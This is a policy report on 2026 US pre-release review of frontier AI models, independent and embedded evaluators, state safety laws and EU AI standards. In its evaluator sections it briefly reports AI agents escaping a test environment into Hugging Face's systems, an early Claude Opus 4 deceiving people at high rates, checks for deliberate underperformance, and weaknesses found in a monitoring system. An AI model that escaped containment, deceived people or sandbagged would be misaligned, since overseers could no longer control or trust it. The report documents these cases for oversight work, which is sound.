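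### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was doing so at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. According to RANE, OpenAI also said that such an arrangement should not become the normal way to release models in the long run.

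CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the model for wide release. OpenAI launched it on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview.

Altman's statement is unusually good evidence, because a chief executive preparing to sell shares has little reason to tell customers that the government has overruled his launch plan. The delay and the restricted access both count as changes to the release. But the government made a request, and nobody has published an order. Its influence therefore depended on what OpenAI thought would happen if it refused, and Anthropic had lost its best products overnight two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's loss. OpenAI said publicly that cooperating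 was the best route to wider access, which is compatible with that view.

The administration wants to be sure of the safeguards first because models at this level are so powerful, according to an unnamed source quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. Some of the president's allies objected. David Sacks, formerly his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that restricting access to the best American models risked undercutting Trump's pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). RANE similarly warned that Chinese competitors could sell their models abroad while American laboratories waited for clearance.

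### The confidential framework

The executive order called for a written framework within 60 days. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Fortune (2026), officials went through the framework the next day with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and said they would not publish it.

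Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from people who attended those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, companies must limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. If companies do so, it would avoid some of the trouble with GPT-5.5.

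Because of the secrecy, companies that were not briefed may know too little about the process to take part, industry figures told Semafor. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Since June, officials have also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government puts the order into effect, according to Gizmodo.

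Protect Democracy requested the White House's AI pre-release review framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government told it that all 30 relevant records were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of withheld records, which includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government's grounds include an exemption for classified national security information. But in August a White House official had dismissed questions by saying that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone. The two positions are hard to reconcile unless officials classified the text in between.

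The list also contains 28 messages to laboratories, dated 25 June to 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials were therefore still clearing individual customers more than two months after GPT-5.6 became available to everyone. The messages do not show how often officials refused.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, external audits and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials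 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so it does not add to the government's power to stop a release.

### Is this a licensing system?

Critics with different politics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that companies need permission in practice though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion on 26 June, as the limits on GPT-5.6 emerged. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market institute, told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something more arbitrary and burdensome than its predecessor had.

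In Just Security's analysis of the executive order, the author expects courts to quickly strike down any attempt to make the permits mandatory, because the order invokes no statute. On this view, the leading companies cooperate mostly because they benefit. They help write the rules and become the government's partners, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations, saying that no single laboratory should make such decisions alone.

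Some evidence supports each account. OpenAI complained publicly about the limits on GPT-5.6, which suggests it was not getting what it wanted, but it also commented on the draft framework and favours compulsory testing. The expectation that courts would step in has not yet been properly tested, because the government used export controls, which do rest on statutes, and OpenAI agreed to the government's request.

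"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI between 12 June and 9 July, when neither could offer its best model to the public until officials agreed. It is less clear whether the term still fits. OpenAI chose to hold back its next major model, Astra, and no one has shown that officials have blocked a release since July. But companies may now plan their launches around what officials will accept, which would leave officials with little reason to block them.

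### The case for review, and what is wrong with this version

Few of the critics oppose review itself. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by an AI policy consultant, starts from the premise that pre-release security review is reasonable in principle. Governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades, and a model that can find security holes is one of them. If a criminal uses such a model to break into a hospital, the harm falls on patients who never agreed to the model's terms. A few weeks of restricted access give defenders time to repair their systems first. The executive order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help. Anthropic itself said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent,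 fair and clear.

The main objection is that nobody outside the process can tell what would make officials stop a model. The legal basis is also doubtful. A voluntary framework may not need a statute, but it is hard to call this one voluntary if refusing could lead to an export control. The only withheld record the government cites on its legal authority is a draft of the executive order dated 24 May.

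Another concern is favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refusing the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The suspicion has some basis, though, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. A federal judge wrote that the Pentagon's measures in that dispute "appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. However, the government lifted the export control within three weeks and also asked OpenAI, which had a Pentagon contract, to accept limits, which counts against the idea that the control was another attempt to punish Anthropic.

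Only the choosing of customers has happened so far. The government says it is withholding the 28 messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This suggests that laboratories nominate organisations and officials approve them. That would be less drastic than officials choosing the organisations themselves, but it would still let officials veto who can buy a commercial product. Researchers, small firms and civil society groups that no laboratory nominates have no obvious way to get access. Just Security reports that A&O Shearman, a large law firm, advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of being chosen.

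All of these measures are based on national-security concerns. The NSA's benchmarks measure cyber capability, and the June directive was about who was foreign. Neither covers everyday harms to consumers, and nor do CAISI's tests. American customers lost Fable although the government's stated concern was foreigners, and businesses that had built on Fable had no warning.

### What published rules would change

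De Mooy proposes rules that need not reveal any secret test. Export controls are a precedent. For decades the government has published thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies could work out their obligations while the assessment methods stayed classified.

A published threshold would let a developer predict before a training run ends whether the government will want to review the model. The simplest threshold would be the amount of computing used in training. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill before Congress, sets it at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Computing is easy to measure, but developers can stay just under the threshold, and later training can make a model much more capable without crossing it. De Mooy would therefore use computing only as a first screen and add tests for dangerous capabilities.

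In the Fable case, the missing threshold concerned safeguards. Every model on the market can be jailbroken to some degree, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would justify recalling all of them. A usable rule would have to specify how much extra help to an attacker is too much. With such a rule, Anthropic and the government might still have disagreed about Fable, but the disagreement would have been about how much extra help it gave attackers.

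Deadlines would have made less difference in June, when GPT-5.6 waited thirteen days, well inside the 30 days in the executive order. But the order does not make clear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. De Mooy suggests that when the deadline passes, the model should be released by default unless officials invoke a named legal power and give their reasons in writing. This would put pressure on the testers at CAISI, which is short of money. A dangerous model could be released before testing was finished, or officials could ban a model when they only needed another week. Allowing a short extension with published reasons would deal with most of these problems.

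Court review would matter most for orders like the one of 12 June. The main export-control statute, from 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, though companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Such arguments can succeed, as in the Pentagon case, where the judge found the measures to be illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Congress could give developers the right to written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge, who could examine classified evidence in private. Officials would then have to justify an order to someone outside the administration. Had that been required, they might have sent Anthropic a more detailed letter.

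However, courts are slow by this industry's standards, so a right of appeal would help the next developer more than the one whose model is already offline. Anthropic had its models back in nineteen days, and most lawsuits would not get past the first filings in that time. Protect Democracy asked for an urgent injunction on 1 September, but in early November the framework was still secret and Bot Mutiny could find no ruling on the government's reasons.

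## Independent evaluators and required audits

Unlike the Commerce Department, independent evaluators cannot stop a release. Like government testers, they see only what a laboratory agrees to show them, and the laboratory can ignore what they find. But many can publish their results, which the American government's testers have had to stop doing. Since September 2025, three US states have passed laws that require the largest laboratories to publish safety information, and one of those laws will also require audits.

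### How an outside evaluation works

Outside evaluators first negotiate with the developer over what they may see, how long they will have access, and what they may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its older contracts. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Anything they discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information.

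The evaluators then test the model, read the company's evidence, or often both. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5, outside groups tested its ability to work alone on long tasks, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. Some got versions with fewer safeguards. Others read the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, to check whether it was deliberately underperforming. Reading the company's evidence is closer to what an auditor does. To review one chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, an evaluator based in Berkeley) read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

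Finally the evaluators write a report, the company asks for redactions, and the evaluators publish what is left.

Until recently, evaluators did most of this work on the finished model, shortly before launch. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues that this is too late because some of the worst dangers can arise while a company is still using a model internally. It adds that many dangers depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo's main example is an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo and others therefore want "embedded" evaluators,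 who work inside the laboratory with access similar to an employee's.

METR, Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits. Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Apollo Research and Goodfire are companies. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic also uses Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

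### The access terms of 2026

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. Reuters reported that both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a source cited in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

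Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

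OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four evaluators. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research and Transluce gave their own accounts of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

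| Arrangement | Scope and access | Who pays | Publication | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits | METR takes no money from AI companies | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrowly defined redactions | METR can question a redaction in public without revealing what it covers |
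| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second study, of OpenAI's monitors, was still under discussion in November | METR takes no money from AI companies | Independent, with redactions and possible delay | OpenAI's general procedure, which involves a board committee |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | Payment on offer under OpenAI's 2025 policy | Two reports. OpenAI cannot cut a finding just because it is unfavourable | Apollo can say what OpenAI withheld and how that limits its conclusions |
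| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, studying OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a handful of models | No fee. OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks | Independent, with redactions, but nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally | First OpenAI's contact person, then executives, then the board committee |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs by examining the model's internal workings | Payment on offer under OpenAI's 2025 policy | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some | OpenAI's general procedure, which involves a board committee |

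The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. The foundation is the nonprofit connected to the company.

Anthropic's terms are more generous. Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages.

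Apollo's rules on conversations limit what it can publish. For example, if an engineer on OpenAI's approved list tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless it finds independent proof, such as the system's logs, or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. If the engineer is not on the list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so an employee who is worried about their own manager would probably keep quiet.

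Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what evaluators investigate. It also notes that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's alignment study would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

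Mowshowitz (2026) may give the fairest assessment, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the programme because OpenAI picked credible partners without being forced to, but says it does not meet Altman's promise. The programme does let METR choose its own priorities and experiments within the training run it is studying, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

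Most of this work concerns training and internal use, so it bears on release decisions only indirectly. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), however, Transluce expects to study release decisions directly in 2027, by examining how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public.

### What evaluators' findings have changed

In a 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI set out to explain how outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. The post's best example is gpt-oss, the model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. To find out whether a criminal could retrain the model into a dangerous tool for biological or cyber attacks, OpenAI tried to do so itself and asked outside assessors to criticise its method over several weeks. It changed the final retraining process in response, and recorded which recommendations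 it adopted and why it rejected others. METR, one of the reviewers, published a summary of its review in October.

The review was useful and well timed, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. But the recorded changes were to OpenAI's tests and documentation. OpenAI does not report that the review altered the model, the terms or the release date, so the case belongs in the second row of the scale, disclosure only.

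METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had a similar effect. The chapter it reviewed argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating AI research. METR then updated its review to reflect the revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR (2026) published both versions of the review on 8 May, with an account of the differences. Readers got a more accurate report, but Opus 4.6 was already on sale, so the review again changed only what was disclosed.

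METR openly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Safety frameworks depend on such thresholds because crossing one is supposed to make a company act, so evaluators can help by giving an outside view on whether a model has crossed one.

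A larger study by METR, published the same day, 5 November, found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Redactions had caused almost no problem earlier that year in METR's joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

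Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, arguing that what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and that disclosing it would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible, but it would justify withholding the evidence for almost any finding about rapid progress, and those are the findings the public most needs to check. The study began before the October agreement and was separate from it, so it is too early to say whether "narrowly defined" redactions will be narrower.

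McCandlish also promised new steps to strengthen safety in the coming weeks. On 30 November, two days after the British prime minister's call, Anthropic announced the six-week delay. METR's report is therefore another possible cause of the delay, as is Anthropic's own call in September for a slower pace across the industry.

The clearest published advice against a release came from Apollo. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early version and advised against deploying it, even internally. In tests where deception would help the model reach its goal, it deceived people at very high rates. Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version. Apollo's findings may well have changed the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's own staff had also found serious problems in the early version, and developers routinely improve early versions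 anyway.

Evaluators also find faults that have little to do with a particular release. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks in 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Some findings have their effect through politics. After the November report, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law in the state assembly, was among those who called for new regulation.

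### What state law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

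Developers covered by the law must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risk, and to state in its release report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, so a company that involved none could comply by saying so.

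From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state has already opened registration for these developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went much further. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the fines before the law took effect. The amended law is close to California's.

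Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

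These laws mostly require what the leading laboratories already did, and the external auditors promised under September's White House accord are due a year before the Illinois audits begin. But the laws make it harder to back out, because a company that abandoned its framework or hid an incident would be breaking the law as well as a promise. They also cover rich companies that never made voluntary commitments.

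None of the three lets an official block a model because of what a report or audit contains. If an auditor found in 2028 that a laboratory had skipped half its promised tests, the laboratory could still launch a new model the next day, though it would risk a fine, a lawsuit and awkward questions from customers and insurers. A $1 million fine alone would not deter a company like Anthropic, which took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

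An audit can check whether a company followed its own framework or whether the framework is good enough. Checking compliance is much easier, but it gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its protections fell behind, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would no longer test that pledge. European rules on outside evaluation take a somewhat different approach, through a code of practice.

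### Independence and accreditation

An evaluator can depend on a laboratory for access, money and staff, and access is the hardest to do without. The laboratory decides whom to invite, and may not invite back an evaluator who embarrasses it. Access can also be limited in time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate, at first for two days and eventually for six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

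Funding is easier to deal with, at least for nonprofits. METR relies on donations and public funds, including some from the British government's AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce accepts no fee for its pilot. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of what they find, and some decline payment.

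Evaluators that are companies have more complicated ties. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the laboratory it examines or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture, whose Faculty business is one of Anthropic's evaluators, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is so large that it may not count as dependent on Anthropic, but it could lose a valuable partnership. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't sold. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's present work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work.

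Few people have the skills for this work, and many learned them at the laboratories. For example, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. A ban on former employees would exclude much of the available expertise, so OpenAI's rules for embedded evaluators instead include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, so it could keep out a known critic by citing security or a conflict of interest.

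Evaluators have proposed their own remedies. METR wants laboratories to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of an evaluation, which Transluce will use to report the conditions of its pilot. These rules let readers judge how far to trust a report, but they cannot make a laboratory accept the conditions.

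Another remedy is to accredit auditors, as governments do with accountants. An accrediting body would test auditors' competence, set rules on conflicts of interest, inspect a sample of their work and withdraw accreditation from those who failed to meet its standards. A laboratory could then not meet an audit requirement by hiring a friendly firm with no reputation to lose. Accreditation would also give honest auditors some protection, because a client who disliked their findings would find the next firm bound by the same rules.

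Accounting also shows the limits of accreditation. Arthur Andersen was a licensed auditor when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In the year before the collapse, it earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect audit firms, restricting the other services an auditor can sell to its clients, and moving the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its directors. The last two changes would be easy to copy for AI, and Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would probably have to change to comply with them. A state could go further by charging laboratories a levy and assigning the auditors itself.

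Introducing a strict accreditation scheme too early could do harm, because large consulting firms can afford certification far more easily than a small nonprofit, and nonprofits have done most of the best published work so far. What the audits cover also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The 2026 agreements with OpenAI are almost entirely about whether models escape human control, and an accredited profession built around that question might do little for someone misled by a chatbot about a loan.

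Accountants also had agreed methods long before they had an inspection board, but AI evaluators do not have them yet. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, wrote afterwards that they lacked good ways to understand what AI agents are doing and aiming at when many work together. An accrediting body could check that an auditor was honest and well trained, but it would have no reliable method to train auditors in for that kind of incident.

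## European standards and the code of practice for AI

The European Union is trying to give AI developers agreed methods like those accountants have, and it has left private standards bodies to write most of them. The law behind this effort, the AI Act, was published in July 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

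The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and make it possible for people to oversee the system, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much bias is too much. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. A voluntary code of practice does a similar job for general-purpose models, but it has different authors and a weaker legal effect.

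### From the request to the Official Journal

A harmonised standard begins with a formal request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Three organisations can receive one: CEN (most sectors), CENELEC (electrical products) and ETSI (telecommunications). For AI, the Commission chose CEN and CENELEC. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) describes the Commission's 2022 complaint that some multinationals held more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing all other interests. Officials, standards bodies and civil society groups negotiate much of a request's content before the Commission issues it, and the request then needs the standards bodies' acceptance. The AI request of May 2023 covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

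CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to a joint committee called JTC 21, which they had founded in June 2021. Its members, national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, appoint the experts who write the texts in working groups. The experts work by consensus, so they keep negotiating until nobody still has a serious objection. By November 2025 the committee had 40 projects finished or under way, 31 of which it intended as harmonised standards.

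Once a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then hold a formal vote. Since 2022, EU law has allowed only representatives of the national bodies to make decisions on standards the Commission has requested, so a company can attend and argue but cannot vote in its own name.

The Commission then checks the finished text against the Act and its own request. It often hires outside consultants for this, but for AI it is using its own staff, mainly from the AI Office, the department that supervises the Act. Their checklist includes whether the text is clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices and whether someone else could repeat the tests and get the same result.

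If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then is a company that follows the standard presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. This is called the presumption of conformity. For example, if an official doubts that a company's system keeps adequate records of its decisions, the official has to show that the records are inadequate if the company followed a cited standard on record-keeping. A company that used its own method has to prove that the method was good enough. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on record-keeping would not help a company accused of using biased data. Companies don't have to use the standards, but most will probably find them the easiest way to comply.

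### What the Commission can refuse

The European Commission's main power is to refuse to cite a standard. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. It cannot write the technical content. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it has no power to interfere with the substance of a draft as long as the standard follows EU law and meets the Act's requirements. Seven Commission officials attend JTC 21 as non-voting observers.

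In practice the officials have more influence than this suggests. In February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed every draft and told the committee where it fell short, for instance in how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Drafters have good reason to listen, because the officials will later decide whether the standards are cited. JTC 21 members also told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had objected to drafts that conflicted with the Act, but the two treat this cautiously because it rests on a few off-the-record interviews.

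In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures, giving the six most delayed drafts to a small drafting group to finish before the usual working groups saw them again. Some national bodies, including European ones, were unhappy with this. Hennessy and Mügge argue that the Commission went well beyond its remit if it pressed for this step. The Commission's role is unclear, because CEN and CENELEC said only that they had consulted their institutional partners and the civil society organisations that the EU funds to take part.

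If standards are missing or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission issue its own rules instead, called "common specifications", though it cannot write the standards themselves. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to issue any common specifications for the time being and might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

### Who writes the drafts

Outsiders cannot easily find out who takes part in drafting the standards. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The drafts are confidential too. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to open up the process, but even the newsletter refers readers to their national standards body for details.

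*Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify the members of JTC 21. The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added people whom others had described as members, and checked conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people they found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

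In March 2025 the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results showed that more than half of the experts came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

Neither count is reliable enough to settle the matter. Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete, and the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias. The Commission gave the Ombudsman no response rate for the questionnaire, and outsiders cannot open the platform that holds the results. The two counts also use different categories, so a self-employed consultant with a software company as a client counts as industry in the first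 but could honestly have ticked "independent" in the second. The Commission had accepted in January 2025 that industry made up the majority.

Membership counts also leave out much of how companies influence standards. A multinational can join national bodies in several countries where it has offices. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. Someone active in a national committee said that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though a delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee has agreed. Those committees also lean towards industry. Two of the 89 members of Britain's committee came from civil society.

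The Commission replies that standards need technical expertise and that companies will be their main users. It also rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason to have companies in the committee but a weak reason to keep their names secret, since publishing each expert's employer and clients would not exclude anyone.

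The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. In that order, they are Small Business Standards, which gets an average of €1.65 million a year, ANEC (€1.37 million), ECOS (€833,000) and ETUC (€366,000). The money covers all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. They have no vote but do have some influence, because Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly just follows the AI work.

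### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best evidence on whether large companies get their way comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI. Companies can be certified against it. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and adopting the international standard would have saved work, above all for multinationals that already used it. An expert who sat on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the editor for the subject in JTC 21.

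The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. It found basic differences between the standard and the Act in what they mean by risk and in what their management systems are for. In the standard, risk means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment program wrongly rejected older applicants, a company using the standard's definition might list the danger of a lawsuit and weigh it against the money the program saves. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them sues. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, added that the standard concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act concerns products.

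The committee went through the international text line by line, kept what fitted and wrote the rest itself. The companies that wanted to adopt the text whole lost, even though they had written much of it and had many people at the meetings, which counts against the strongest claims about corporate control. But the dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year, and some people involved suspected that large companies did not mind. Corporate Europe Observatory offers no proof that anyone caused the delay on purpose.

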